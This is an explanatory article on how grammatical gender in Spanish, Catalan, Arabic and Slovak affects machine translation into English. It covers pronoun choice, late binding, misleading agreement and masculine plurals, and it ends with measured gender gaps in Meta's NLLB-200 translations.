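# Grammatical gender and machine translation into English

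## What is grammatical gender, and what does English have instead?

Grammatical gender is the sorting of all the nouns in a language into classes, such as masculine and feminine, that affect the form of other words. Spanish, Catalan, Arabic and Slovak have it. English doesn't sort nouns such as "book" and "table" this way, but it does have the pronouns "he" and "she". When machine translation software translates a Spanish sentence into English, part of the gender is therefore lost, and sometimes the English needs a "he" or "she" that isn't in the Spanish. The same problems arise with the other three languages.

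### Agreement, and the gender of a person

In Spanish a white table is "la mesa blanca" and a white book is "el libro blanco". The article and adjective differ because "mesa" is feminine and "libro" is masculine, though neither object has a sex. Changing a word to match the gender of a noun or person is called agreement, and linguists use it to decide whether a language has gender. *The dynamics of gender complexity* repeats Charles Hockett's 1958 definition of genders as "classes of nouns reflected in the behavior of associated words".

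Corbett's *Number of Genders* uses Russian to show how strict the test for gender is. In "the magazine lay on the table", the Russian verb is "ležal", but it becomes "ležala" with a book and "ležalo" with a letter. Only the noun and the verb's form change, so Russian has at least three genders: masculine, feminine and neuter. A noun's ending does not prove its gender. "Djadja" (uncle) looks feminine, but the words around it take masculine forms. Separate words for males and females are not enough either. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has "tádà" for a boy and "férò" for a girl, but it has no gender system because no other word changes to match.

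Linguists disagree about whether the definition of grammatical gender must involve sex. Corbett's definition leaves sex out, so he can count around twenty genders in Nigerian Fula. Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019), in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, prefer a narrower definition from R. M. W. Dixon, which also requires the classes to correlate considerably with sex. The four languages discussed here have grammatical gender under either definition.

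The grammatical gender of a noun that refers to a person does not always match that person's own gender. "La víctima" (the victim) is feminine whoever the victim is. *El género en español* (2016) gives this example: "La víctima, un hombre joven, fue trasladada al hospital más cercano" (the victim, a young man, was taken to the nearest hospital). The participle "trasladada" is feminine because "víctima" is. The gender of the person spoken of is called referential gender, as distinct from the grammatical gender of the word used. If the story continued in English, the next sentence would need "he", but a program that treated the feminine endings as information about the person would write "she".

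Some Spanish nouns for people keep the same gender whether they refer to a man or a woman. "Persona" is always feminine, and "personaje" (a character in a story) is always masculine. Other nouns have one form but accept either article. "La pianista" refers to a woman, and only the article shows this. Most nouns for people are more regular, and Gygax and colleagues describe a considerable correspondence between the gender of such nouns and that of the people they refer to. A translator can usually infer one from the other, but has to know the exceptions.

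The two kinds of gender sometimes conflict within a passage. The German noun phrase "das Mädchen" (the girl) is neuter. Gygax and colleagues note that words close to the noun tend to follow its grammatical gender, while a pronoun further away may be either "es" (it) or "sie" (she).

Cao and Daumé III (2019) distinguish lexical gender from grammatical and referential gender in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, a paper on how software works out which words refer to the same person. "Mother" and "Mrs" are female by meaning, whether or not they refer to an actual woman. Their example "Every son loves his parents" refers to no particular son, so it has no referential gender, but English still uses "his".

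### Where English stands

Languages fall roughly into three kinds, and in the kind with grammatical gender, it is hard to mention a person without choosing a gendered form. *Examining the glottal stop as a mark of gender-inclusive language in German* compares English "the referee is unfair", which leaves the referee's gender open, with Spanish, which requires either "el árbitro es injusto" or "la árbitra es injusta". Three words change between the two Spanish versions.

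Genderless languages, at the other end, have no gender agreement and use one pronoun for both "he" and "she". *Translate With Care* (2025) cites Finnish "hän" and Turkish "o". More than half of the languages in Corbett's sample, 144 of 256, have no gender system. Their speakers can still talk about women and men. Turkish has "kız" for a girl and "erkek" for a man, and Stahlberg, Braun and colleagues know of no language that lacks words for female and male.

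English sits in between. Mohammadi (2025), in *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian*, lists the places where English shows a person's gender: personal pronouns, possessives such as "his" and "her", and words like "man" and "woman". Articles, adjectives and verbs never show it. (The three-way split is a simplification. Gygax and colleagues use five groups, with Norwegian and Dutch between Spanish and English, and Basque, which has a few traces of gender, next to Turkish.)

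Whether English has grammatical gender depends on whether a pronoun agrees with its noun or only refers to the same person. Corbett treats "the girl ... she" as agreement and so counts English as a gender language, though of a rare type in which pronouns are the only evidence. Cao and Daumé III take the more common view that English has no grammatical gender, and note that others contest this. Many linguists call the English system "natural gender", but Nissen, in *Aspects of translating gender*, prefers "pronominal gender", since there is nothing natural about a ship being "she". Kibort and Corbett, in *Gender*, point out that a ship can be "she" but cannot be "who". The choice of label matters little for translation. The important difference is that English "she" normally matches the gender of the person, while Spanish "la" matches the gender of the noun.

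English is only partly gender-neutral. Most of its nouns for people, such as "teacher", "neighbour" and "doctor", fit anyone, and so do "I", "you", "we" and "they". But it is hard to write more than a sentence or two about one person without a pronoun, and the ordinary third-person singular ones are "he" and "she". The possessives "his" and "her" also match the owner's gender, so "her book" identifies the owner as female, while Spanish "su libro" does not.

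Singular "they" lets an English writer avoid specifying gender, but the writer has to decide to use it. Writers have used it for centuries, and Gygax and colleagues recount how nineteenth-century grammarians attacked it in favour of a generic "he". Cao and Daumé III reported that people's acceptance of it was still fairly low, even though its use had grown. When English requires a choice depends on what the source language has already shown, and the four languages differ in this more than their common label suggests.

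### Spanish, Catalan, Arabic and Slovak

Speakers of all four languages leave out the subject pronoun when the verb form makes it unnecessary, as in Spanish "llegó" (he, she or it arrived). Two short sentences, with the pronoun dropped wherever the language allows it, show what gender information remains.

| Language | "I was tired" (a man speaking) | "I was tired" (a woman speaking) | "He arrived" | "She arrived" |
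|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | estaba cansado | estaba cansada | llegó | llegó |
| Catalan | estava cansat | estava cansada | va arribar | va arribar |
| Arabic | kuntu mutʿaban | kuntu mutʿabatan | waṣala | waṣalat |
| Slovak | bol som unavený | bola som unavená | prišiel | prišla |
| English | I was tired | I was tired | he arrived | she arrived |

**Spanish** has two genders. According to the Spanish academy's grammar, as quoted in Devís Márquez (2018), determiners, quantifiers, adjectives and sometimes other words agree with the noun. Ordinary verb forms such as "llegó" show no gender. Participles show gender after "ser" and "estar" (both "to be"), as "trasladada" does, but not after "haber" (to have).

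A Spanish speaker's gender can therefore stay hidden until an adjective appears. *Gender in translation* (Krankowski, 2002), a post on a translators' forum, gives Nissen's example from a poem by the Mexican writer Rosario Castellanos. The verb "hago" (I do) in the opening line doesn't reveal the speaker's gender. In the next line the speaker boasts of being "culta" (cultured), and the feminine ending shows that she is a woman. An English version that keeps "I" and "cultured" loses this information.

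**Catalan** is close to Spanish. Every noun is masculine or feminine, and for objects the choice is arbitrary. The training text *Llenguatge igualitari en els texts i documents de l'Administració* notes that nothing about the idea of a table ("taula") is feminine and nothing about the idea of a book ("llibre") is masculine. The feminine noun "criatura" and the masculine noun "infant" can both refer to a child of either sex. Articles and adjectives agree with the noun's gender, but ordinary verb forms do not.

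Catalan differs from Spanish in small ways that matter to a translator. Catalan speakers commonly put an article before a first name ("la Maria", "en Joan"), which shows the gender of an unfamiliar name. The object pronouns for "him" and "her" both shorten to "l'" before a vowel, so only the participle distinguishes "l'he vist" (I have seen him) from "l'he vista" (I have seen her). In Spanish, the pronoun shows the gender and the participle stays the same ("lo he visto", "la he visto").

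Modern Standard **Arabic** also has two genders. Kibort and Corbett place it among the languages that assign gender partly by meaning and partly by the form of the noun. Adjectives, demonstratives and relative pronouns agree in gender, as do second- and third-person verbs. "Kataba" is "he wrote" and "katabat" is "she wrote". "You wrote" is "katabta" when addressing a man and "katabti" when addressing a woman. The first person, "katabtu" (I wrote), is the same for everyone.

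Much of this disappears in everyday Arabic writing, which leaves out short vowels. The same four letters, k-t-b-t, can spell "I wrote", "you wrote" to a man, "you wrote" to a woman, or "she wrote". A program that reads ordinary text may therefore have to work out gender from context, even though the grammar marks it. Plurals of things also take feminine singular agreement, so a pronoun that looks like "she" may refer to several books and should become "they" in English.

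**Slovak** has three genders, and within the masculine it separates living beings from things. Adjectives agree with the noun ("dobrý", "dobrá", "dobré", all meaning "good"), as do demonstratives and most possessives. Unlike the other three, Slovak marks the speaker's gender on the verb. A man says "bol som" (I was) and a woman says "bola som", because the past tense uses an old participle that agrees with the subject, as the Russian verbs in Corbett's example do. The conditional works the same way. The present tense shows no gender, and neither does the past plural, where "boli" (were) is used for men, women and things. Like German "das Mädchen", Slovak "dievča" (girl) is neuter.

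A Slovak diary in the past tense reveals its writer's gender in nearly every sentence, but an English translation doesn't have to. In the third person, English does need a gender, to choose between "he arrived" and "she arrived". Slovak and fully vowelled Arabic provide it, but in Spanish and Catalan a translator has to infer it from context.

### The masculine generic

Even when a word shows gender, a masculine form may not refer to a man. All four languages have masculine generics, which are masculine forms used for mixed groups or for people of unknown gender. The Real Academia Española (2020), in a report on inclusive language in the Spanish constitution, gives the example "los pasajeros del avión" (the passengers on the plane). The noun and article are masculine, but Spanish speakers take the phrase to include the women on board.

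Masculine plurals for mixed groups are often easy to translate into English, since words like "passengers" have no gender. Family words need more care. "Mis padres" usually means "my parents" rather than "my fathers", and the academy concedes that "¿cuántos hermanos tienes?" can be unclear out of context, because "hermanos" can mean siblings or only brothers. Not all masculine plurals are commonly used for mixed groups. "Los enfermeros" seldom includes female nurses, which the academy attributes to the long predominance of women in nursing.

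Scholars disagree about what the form means. The academy holds that it includes women and does not hide them. Mendívil Giró, in *El masculino inclusivo en español*, goes further and argues that masculine nouns for people, with some exceptions, carry no information about sex. Gutiérrez Ordóñez, in *Género, sexo y formación de femeninos*, finds two meanings in "hombre" (man), one for a human being and one for a male human being. But Gygax and colleagues review experiments in which readers had difficulty reaching the generic meaning. For a translator, a feminine form that describes a particular woman is good evidence of her gender, but a masculine form can mean either a man or someone whose gender nobody has specified.

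### How a translation program chooses words

Whatever a modern translation program can do with "la víctima", it learned from text people wrote, because nobody writes these facts into it as rules. The program is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers are set by training on text. Dedicated translation models learn from many millions of sentences paired with human translations. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn mostly from general text in many languages, and then from examples of instructions and good responses.

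Both kinds produce a translation piece by piece, where a piece is a word or part of one. Given the source and the English written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In training, it sees the piece that a human writer actually used, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make that piece more probable. For a source sentence x and a translation made of pieces y₁, y₂, ..., yₙ, the probability of the whole is a product:

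P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × ... × P(yₙ | x, y₁, ..., yₙ₋₁)

A decoding rule then turns probabilities into text. Suppose that after "The victim was" a model gives "taken" a probability of 0.6, "transferred" 0.25 and "moved" 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable piece, "taken". Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it produces "taken" about six times in ten. Beam search extends several partial translations at once and returns the one with the best overall score. The model generates the English from left to right, so an opening "he" or "she" is produced before the rest of the sentence, although the model can usually use the whole source text. Some language models also write out working before they answer, so they can draft a sentence and change it.

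### What the scores measure

Researchers usually grade translations by automatically comparing them with a human translation, called the reference. Two common scores, spBLEU and chrF, run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a closer match. spBLEU splits the text into word pieces and looks at runs of one, two, three and four pieces in the output. It calculates the share of each length that also occurs in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. chrF compares runs of one to six characters. It measures both how much of the output occurs in the reference and how much of the reference occurs in the output, and gives the second more weight.

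Neither score gives more weight to the words that matter most. For example, a follow-up sentence about the young man in the Spanish example might have the reference translation "He was taken to the nearest hospital." If each word and the full stop count as one piece, two possible translations score as follows.

| Output | Man's gender | spBLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was taken to the nearest hospital. | wrong | 84 | 96 |
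| He was moved to the nearest hospital. | right | 59 | 74 |

The sentence that turns the man into a woman scores much higher on both metrics. In spBLEU, the wrong pronoun spoils one of the eight single pieces, one of the seven pairs, one of the six runs of three and one of the five runs of four. The score is therefore the fourth root of 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/2, which is 0.84. "Moved" is a perfectly good translation of "trasladada", but it lowers the score more because it is in the middle of the sentence and breaks more runs.

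The scores have a different problem when the source doesn't specify gender. "Llegó tarde" can mean "he arrived late" or "she arrived late", but a single reference translation contains only one of them, so an output with the other pronoun loses points even though it is equally good. Researchers have to check the gendered words directly to find out how a system treats gender.

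## When does a translation into English have to decide someone's gender?

A translator from Spanish can ignore most of the masculine and feminine endings in a text. The translator has to decide someone's gender only where the English needs "he", "she", "him", "his" or "her", or a noun that specifies gender, such as "brother". How hard the decision is depends on whether and where the source shows the person's gender. The table has one example for each of six cases. The gloss is a word-for-word version, with "f." marking feminine forms.

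| Case | Source | Gloss | Acceptable English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. English drops the gender | Estoy cansada. (Spanish) | am tired-f. | I am tired. |
| 2. The gender moves to a pronoun | Es una buena médica. (Spanish) | is a-f. good-f. doctor-f. | She is a good doctor. |
| 3. Late binding | Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró porque es una buena bibliotecaria. (Spanish) | came at once when found-out because is a-f. good-f. librarian-f. | She came right away when she found out because she is a good librarian. |
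| 4. The source never says | Este año sus estudiantes no han aprobado. (Spanish) | this year his/her/their students not have passed | This year his (or her, or their) students didn't pass. |
| 5. Agreement misleads | Aquesta és la seva germana. (Catalan) | this-f. is the-f. his/her/their-f. sister | This is his (or her, or their) sister. |
| 6. A masculine plural | Tengo dos hermanos. (Spanish) | have two brothers/siblings | I have two brothers. / I have two siblings. |

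### Gender that English drops

Translating the Spanish "Estoy cansada" into English does not require a decision about gender. The "-a" ending shows that the speaker is a woman, but the English is "I am tired" whoever says it, so a program that overlooks the ending can still translate the sentence correctly. The English pronouns "you", "we" and "they" do not show gender either.

In *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2021), a little over a third of the Arabic sentences show gender that English usually leaves out. The corpus pairs Arabic subtitles with English ones that contain "I", "you" or a related form. Linguists marked whether the Arabic showed the gender of the speaker or of the person addressed. In "I'm so happy for you", a woman's word for "happy" is "saʿīda" and a man's is "saʿīd". In "We're ready", a group of women says "mustaʿiddāt" and any other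 group says "mustaʿiddūn". Of 58,035 sentences, 63.7% showed no gender for either person, 30% showed only the addressee's and 5.3% only the speaker's. English does keep some gender, in words like "mom" and "big brother". The share could be quite different in other kinds of text, which have fewer sentences with "I" and "you".

Translation into English also removes the speaker's gender from Slovak past-tense verbs. *Morfologia*, a set of teaching examples from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, gives "študoval som" for a man and "študovala som" for a woman. Both are "I studied" in English.

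Plural pronouns lose their gender too. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (2016) reports that speakers of Spanish and related languages find a masculine plural pronoun for a group of women jarringly wrong. Translating "ellas" as "they" therefore loses information, but it also means the translator doesn't have to choose a gender. *Translation of Pronominal Anaphora between English and Spanish* (2011) tested an early translation program on 775 Spanish pronouns, including dropped ones. The program translated every plural correctly and made all its mistakes in the singular. It is long obsolete, but the grammar behind that result has not changed.

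Even when the English word doesn't show gender, a translator may still need the gender for another part of the sentence. A novel might have «Estoy cansada», dijo, which is "'I'm tired,' she said". "Dijo" can mean "he said" or "she said", so the only evidence for "she" is the "-a" in "cansada", which is lost in "tired".

### From the noun to the pronoun

The doctor in the second example comes from *MiTTenS*, a test set for gender mistranslation (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024). Three Spanish words show that this doctor is a woman, but the English words "a", "good" and "doctor" can't, so the English pronoun has to. The Spanish sentence has no pronoun, so the program must add one and get its gender from the words after the verb.

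Often only one word shows a person's gender, like the article in "la pianista". *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in English and Italian texts, gives the Italian examples "vecchia insegnante", an old teacher who is a woman, and "vecchio insegnante", an old teacher who is a man. Only the adjective differs. Spanish "Es pianista" has no article or adjective, so it can describe a man or a woman.

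A small change of wording can remove the evidence of a person's gender. For *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024) needed Spanish translations of a long list of English descriptions of people. "Deaf" required a masculine and a feminine form, "sordo" and "sorda", but "hard of hearing" could be translated as "con sordera" for anyone. Someone translating from Spanish into English can therefore tell the person's gender from "sorda" but not from "con sordera".

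The evidence may also be in an earlier sentence. Another passage from Robinson and colleagues begins "Mario trabaja como empleado doméstico. Casi no pasa tiempo en su casa" ("Mario works as a housekeeper. He rarely spends time at home"). Nothing in the second Spanish sentence shows Mario's gender, so a program that translates one sentence at a time would have to guess. *Getting the Null Subject Right with Neural Machine Translation*, by Ferlito, describes this problem in Chinese, where verbs have no endings and even the choice between "I" and "it" can depend on an earlier sentence. A Spanish verb ending shows person and number, but a translator can depend on context for gender as much in Spanish as in Chinese.

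Whether the name "Mario" alone would justify "he" is disputed. Alhafni and colleagues told their linguists to assume that any personal name could belong to a man or a woman, however strongly people associate it with one gender. Rescigno and colleagues do the same, except for well-known public figures whose gender an annotator can check. Most translators would write "he" for Mario without hesitation, but the stricter rule makes sense for a test because a name's usual gender can vary by country. Andrea, for example, is usually a woman in Spain and a man in Italy. In the housekeeper passage, a translator hardly needs to rely on the name, since "empleado" is masculine as well.

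### Late binding

In the librarian sentence, the first Spanish word that shows gender is "una", the ninth of eleven, but the English translation begins with "She". Robinson and colleagues use the term "late binding" for passages like this, where the source shows the gender only after English needs a pronoun. They noticed the problem while analysing translation errors and wrote 252 passages to test for it, including versions that differ only in the person's gender.

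The full Spanish sentence shows that the librarian is a woman, and a modern program usually has the whole sentence. But "vino" can mean "he came" or "she came", so the program has to connect the beginning of the sentence with a noun near its end. If it starts the translation with "He came right away when he found out", it can't easily correct the mistake. Ending with "because she is a good librarian" would introduce a second person, and ending with "because he is a good librarian" would repeat the error.

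Spanish grammar does not require the person who came and the librarian to be the same. In a story about a man who hurries to see a librarian he admires, the sentence could mean that he came because she is good at her job. Without such a story, the natural reading is that the sentence is about one person throughout, and the test set counts "she" as the only correct answer. The translator therefore has to decide first that the three verbs share a subject, and then take the gender from the last one.

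Choosing the right pronoun is harder when a passage is split into separate sentences. Robinson and colleagues also give this example: "Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró. Es una buena médica." A program that receives only the first sentence has no evidence that the person is a woman, because "una buena médica" comes in the second. The choice is also hard to postpone in English. Putting the noun first, as in "Being a good librarian, she came right away," still requires a pronoun.

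As in Spanish, the Catalan verb "va venir" (came) shows no gender. Slovak verbs show gender in the past tense but not in the present. When the subject is one person, "prišla" can only mean "she came", except with feminine nouns such as "osoba" (person), which can refer to a man. In "Pracuje v nemocnici a je výborná lekárka" (She works in a hospital and is an excellent doctor), "pracuje" would be the same for a man, so the gender isn't clear until later in the sentence. Arabic third-person verbs show gender in both the past and the present, so a dropped subject seldom causes late binding in speech.

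### When the source never says

Sometimes there is no evidence of a person's gender. The example about the students comes from Roca's (2026) talk *Possessives in Catalan and the structure of DP*, which compares possessives across the Romance languages. "Sus" is plural because there are several students. It doesn't indicate whether the teacher is a man, a woman or more than one person. In formal address, it can also mean "your". A Spanish writer who wants to be clear can use a longer phrase such as "los estudiantes de ella" (the students of her), but readers usually have to rely on context.

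Catalan "seu" and "seva" can also mean "his", "her" or "their", though formal Catalan has a separate word, "llur", for "their". One of Roca's examples is from the northeast of Catalonia: "La seu mà és més petita que la teva." The word-for-word line has "his/her hand", but Roca had to choose one for the full translation, "His hand is smaller than yours."

English sometimes needs a possessive where the source has only an article. Colomines Roque (2016), in *Acquisition of the possessive determiners his and her in pre-adolescent L1 Catalan*, points out that Catalan and Spanish speakers say the equivalent of "I have broken the arm". In the third person, "Se ha roto el brazo" becomes "He has broken his arm" or "She has broken her arm", although nothing in the Spanish sentence shows the person's gender.

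When a sentence mentions two people, a translation into English may have to choose a gender for each. *UD for Slovak*, a Universal Dependencies guide for marking up Slovak grammar, includes the example "uvarila mu obed", which means "she cooked him lunch". The verb ending shows that a woman did the cooking, and "mu" shows that the lunch was for a man or boy (or for someone or something with a neuter noun). The nearest Spanish sentence, "le preparó el almuerzo", doesn't show the gender of either person. It therefore has four possible English translations with "he" or "she" and "him" or "her", and nine if each person may also be "they".

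*Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) sets out alternative translations for sources without gendered pronouns. "Beyza wasn't able to finish her dinner" is equally acceptable with "his" or "their". Turning one version into another takes more than swapping words, because "her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" but to "his" in "her dinner". Switching to "they" may also change the verb, as when "He was the oldest" becomes "They were the oldest".

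A careful reader can sometimes work out a person's gender even when no word ending shows it. For example, "Dio a luz en marzo" means "gave birth in March", so nearly every translator would write "she". A name, a photograph or the previous chapter may also show the person's gender. When there are no such clues, a translation program still has to produce some English, and Ferlito describes the result as a guess that reflects the program's training data.

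Slovak leaves the subject's gender unmarked less often than Spanish does. It does so in the present and the future, for which Slovake.eu, a language-learning site, gives "píše" (writes) and "bude písať" (will write). "Píše list" can therefore mean "He is writing a letter" or "She is writing a letter". Slovak also has the possessive "svoj" (one's own), used when the owner is the subject of the sentence. Popovičová notes in *The reflexive possessive svoj in Slovak* that it serves for every grammatical person, so it can mean "my", "your", "his" or "her". In Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, none of the 324 occurrences of "svoj" in a collection of analysed Slovak sentences is marked for the owner's gender. "Predal svoje auto" means "He sold his car" because the past-tense verb is masculine, but the present-tense "Predáva svoje auto" can mean "He is selling his car" or "She is selling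 her car".

### What Arabic spelling hides

Everyday Arabic writing omits the small marks that show short vowels. Without them, كتبت has four possible readings, as Attia (2006) shows in *An Ambiguity-Controlled Morphological Analyzer for Modern Standard Arabic Modelling Finite State Networks*. The readings have different spellings when the vowels are marked, and FSI Language Courses' *Conjugation of the Arabic Verb كَتَبَ (kataba)* lists them all.

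| Vowelled spelling | Pronunciation | English |
|---|---|---|
| كَتَبْتُ | katabtu | I wrote |
| كَتَبْتَ | katabta | you wrote (to a man) |
| كَتَبْتِ | katabti | you wrote (to a woman) |
| كَتَبَتْ | katabat | she wrote |

A translator into English has an easier task than someone reading the text aloud, because the masculine and feminine forms of "you wrote" have the same translation. The translator still has to decide whether the writer means "I", "you" or "she". The usual risk is therefore misidentifying who acted, which can remove a woman from the story, for example by turning "she wrote" into "I wrote".

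The masculine form isn't ambiguous in this way. "He wrote" is كتب, without the last letter, though Attia points out that those three letters can also spell "books" or "was written". In the present tense, تكتب can mean "she writes" or "you write" (said to a man), while "he writes" starts with a different letter.

Other words usually settle the reading, sometimes late in the sentence. If كتبت is followed by "the letter" and "bi-nafsihā" (herself), the sentence means "She wrote the letter herself". If the last word is instead "bi-nafsī" (myself), it means "I wrote the letter myself". The two sentences are written identically up to that last word, but English needs the subject first. The delay in identifying the subject comes from Arabic spelling rather than grammar.

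Software can try to restore the vowels before translation. The model in *Improving Arabic Diacritization by Learning to Diacritize and Translate* (2021) got feminine words wrong 9.5% to 30.3% more often than masculine ones, depending on the type of word. This is an old result from one model, but it shows that the spelling problem can affect men and women unequally.

### Endings that agree with something else

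A feminine ending doesn't always show the gender of the person whose pronoun the translator needs. In Catalan "la seva germana" ("his sister" or "her sister"), "la" and "seva" are feminine because "germana" is. "His brother" and "her brother" are both "el seu germà". Spanish "su" has only one singular form, so it gives no false clue. Arabic and Slovak do distinguish "his" from "her".

| English | Spanish | Catalan | Arabic | Slovak |
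|---|---|---|---|---|
| his sister | su hermana | la seva germana | ukhtuhu | jeho sestra |
| her sister | su hermana | la seva germana | ukhtuhā | jej sestra |
| his brother | su hermano | el seu germà | akhūhu | jeho brat |
| her brother | su hermano | el seu germà | akhūhā | jej brat |

The Slovak words are especially convenient for a translator. *Slovak Sound Check Episode 21*, a language lesson from the public broadcaster STVR, explains that "jeho" (his), "jej" (her) and "ich" (their) never change form, whereas "my" and "your" agree with the thing owned. In "jeho dcéra" (his daughter), "jeho" stays the same even though the noun is feminine.

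In Arabic the possessive is an ending on the noun, so one word can show two people's genders. In "ṣadīqatuhu" ("his friend"), "-at-" shows that the friend is a woman and "-hu" that the other person is a man. The English shows only the man's gender. A program that chose the pronoun by the friend's gender would wrongly write "her friend".

Catalan possessives agree in gender with the noun possessed, so Colomines Roque expected them to cause errors in English. She gave 14 children aged 11 and 12, all speakers of Catalan and Spanish, a translation task and a gap-filling task with "his" and "her". They made many mistakes, but the gender of the thing or person possessed did not seem to explain them. The sample is very small, and she tested children rather than translation programs, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a potentially misleading ending will always cause errors.

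The harder part of translating a possessive from Spanish or Catalan is usually identifying the owner. In *Machine Translation of Spanish Personal and Possessive Pronouns Using Anaphora Probabilities*, Luong, Popescu-Belis and colleagues (2017) started from a system that translated 1,055 of 2,286 Spanish pronouns (46%) correctly into English. Their improved system reached 83% on possessives when they gave it the correct noun for each pronoun. These systems are old, and the first figure also covers personal pronouns, but much of the difficulty evidently lay in working out who or what "su" referred to.

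Feminine agreement can also come from a noun with a fixed gender, such as Spanish "persona". "La persona que llamó dejó su número" means "The person who called left their number", with "his" or "her" instead of "their" if the context shows which. Slovak "osoba" (person) and Arabic "ḍaḥiyya" (victim) are also feminine. Arabic "khalīfa" (caliph) has a feminine suffix, but Alhafni and colleagues point out that it is masculine.

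Things have grammatical gender but no referential gender, so their pronouns usually become "it" in English. "Compré una mesa. Es muy vieja" means "I bought a table. It is very old", although "vieja" could also describe an old woman. "Ella" can mean "she" or "it". Slovak and Arabic possessives can also mislead, because they follow grammatical gender even when the possessor is a thing. In Slovak, "kniha a jej autor" means "the book and its author", but "jej" can also mean "her" and is used here because "kniha" is feminine. "Dievča" (girl) is neuter and takes "jeho", which can also mean "his", so a translator could mistakenly write "his mum" when translating "dievča a jeho mama" (the girl and her mum).

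Gender agreement with nouns for things is sometimes useful, though. In "Ana compró un coche. Es muy viejo", the masculine "viejo" shows that the car is old, not Ana, so the English pronoun should be "it". If Ana had bought a table, "Es muy vieja" could grammatically describe Ana or the table, and the translator would have to rely on common sense. In Catalan, word order can also help. Roca compares "la seva tapa" with "la tapa seva", both literally "the lid of his, hers or its". The first can refer to Maria's lid or the frying pan's, but the second can only refer to Maria's, because a possessive after the noun must refer to a human owner.

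### Masculine plurals and unknown people

In "Tengo dos hermanos", "hermanos" can mean "brothers" or "siblings". Translating it as "siblings" is always correct but sounds stiff in conversation, where an English speaker who knew their genders would say "two brothers" or "a brother and a sister". The feminine "dos hermanas" only means "two sisters". Catalan "germans" has the same double meaning as "hermanos", and Arabic "ikhwa" can too. Slovak has separate words, "bratia" for brothers and "súrodenci" for siblings.

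Like family words, words for children can require a decision about gender. Tan and colleagues translated an English sentence about "Aboriginal children" into Spanish, and their versions include both "las niñas aborígenes" and "los niños aborígenes". Translated into English, "las niñas" would be "the girls", while "los niños" could be "the boys" or "the children".

Here too, the words that settle the translation may come later in the sentence. "Tengo tres hijos" by itself could mean "I have three sons", but "Tengo tres hijos, dos niñas y un niño" has to be "I have three children, two girls and a boy".

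A masculine singular can also refer to someone whose gender nobody knows. "Si viene un médico, dile que espere" means "If a doctor comes, tell them to wait", although an older English style would use "him", and the Spanish speaker may have a man in mind. The Arabic proverb "man jadda wajada" (whoever works hard succeeds) has two masculine verbs but applies to everyone. Arabic third-person verbs always show a gender, so Arabic most often leaves a person's gender open by using the masculine in this general sense. When to use "they" for such people depends partly on taste and partly on what readers will accept.

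### The six cases in four languages

The number of gendered endings in a language is a poor guide to how hard it is to translate into English. Slovak verbs show gender more often than Spanish verbs do, which leaves the translator with fewer decisions, and much of the gender marking in a source text isn't needed in English. Errors should therefore cluster where the program has to connect a pronoun with a distant or easily missed cue, where an ending agrees with something other than the person's gender, and where the source doesn't indicate the person's gender at all. In this last case, "he" and "she" are both acceptable, so only a pattern over many sentences can reveal a bias.

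| Case | Spanish | Catalan | Arabic | Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. English drops the gender | adjectives: "estoy cansada" | adjectives: "estic cansada" | adjectives, and "you" in verbs and possessives | adjectives, and past-tense "I" and "you" |
| 2. The gender moves to a pronoun | from an article, adjective or noun | the same, or from the article before a name | often already on the verb or a pronoun | often on a past-tense verb, otherwise on an adjective or noun |
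| 3. Late binding | possible in any tense | possible in any tense | mainly through unvowelled spelling | in the present and future |
| 4. The source never says | dropped subjects, "su" | dropped subjects, "seu" and "seva" | rare in the third person, apart from masculine generics | dropped subjects in the present and future, and "svoj" with them |
| 5. Agreement misleads | "persona", things | "persona", things, "la seva germana" | "ḍaḥiyya", things and their plurals | "osoba", things, "dievča" |
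| 6. A masculine plural | "hermanos": brothers or siblings | "germans": brothers or siblings | "ikhwa": brothers or siblings | "bratia": brothers only, but "študenti": students of any gender |

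## Is the same sentence translated worse when it is about women?

"Estoy cansado" and "Estoy cansada" both mean "I am tired", so a translation program should do equally well whether a man or a woman is speaking. In tests from 2023 and 2024, Meta's translation models did slightly worse on the feminine versions of short sentences than on the masculine ones. This difference in translation quality is called the gender robustness gap. A 2026 test with longer, more natural sentences found mostly small gaps, but the translations were into Basque, not English.

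### Two versions in, one English sentence expected

Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, built 325 English sentences from three patterns: "I'm a [descriptor] person", "I have friends who are [descriptor] people" and "What do you think about [descriptor] children?" They filled the gaps with 118 descriptors, such as "wealthy", "orphan" and "Mormon", and left out combinations that made no sense. Professional linguists translated the sentences into 50 languages, with separate masculine and feminine versions where the language needed them.

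The researchers then translated both versions back into English with NLLB-200, a model that Meta released in 2022 for 200 languages. Both had the same English reference. None of the three patterns needs "he" or "she" in English, so a perfect program would score the same on the masculine and feminine versions. The analysis covered 26 languages, including English, and left out languages with fewer than 100 masculine versions.

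The masculine versions scored 3.8 spBLEU higher on average. The largest gaps were in Arabic (24 points), Latvian (14.9) and Swedish (13.4). In five languages (Lithuanian, Thai, Czech, Dutch and German), the feminine versions scored about as well as the masculine ones or slightly better. Thai had no separate feminine versions, so the researchers used neutral or generic ones.

NLLB-200 correctly translated the Spanish sentence "Tengo amigos huérfanos" as "I have friends who are orphans". When the friends were women, "Tengo amigas huérfanas", it produced "I have friends who are widows". The second translation keeps the friends female but changes whom they lost, from their parents to their husbands.

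This error also helps show how much 3.8 points is. With each word and the full stop again counted as one piece, the "widows" sentence scores 64 out of 100, the fourth root of 6/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4. If one sentence in nine had an error like this and the rest were perfect, the whole set would lose a little under four points. The average gap is therefore similar to one extra wrong word in every nine short sentences, though this is only a rough guide because the real translations were far from perfect to begin with.

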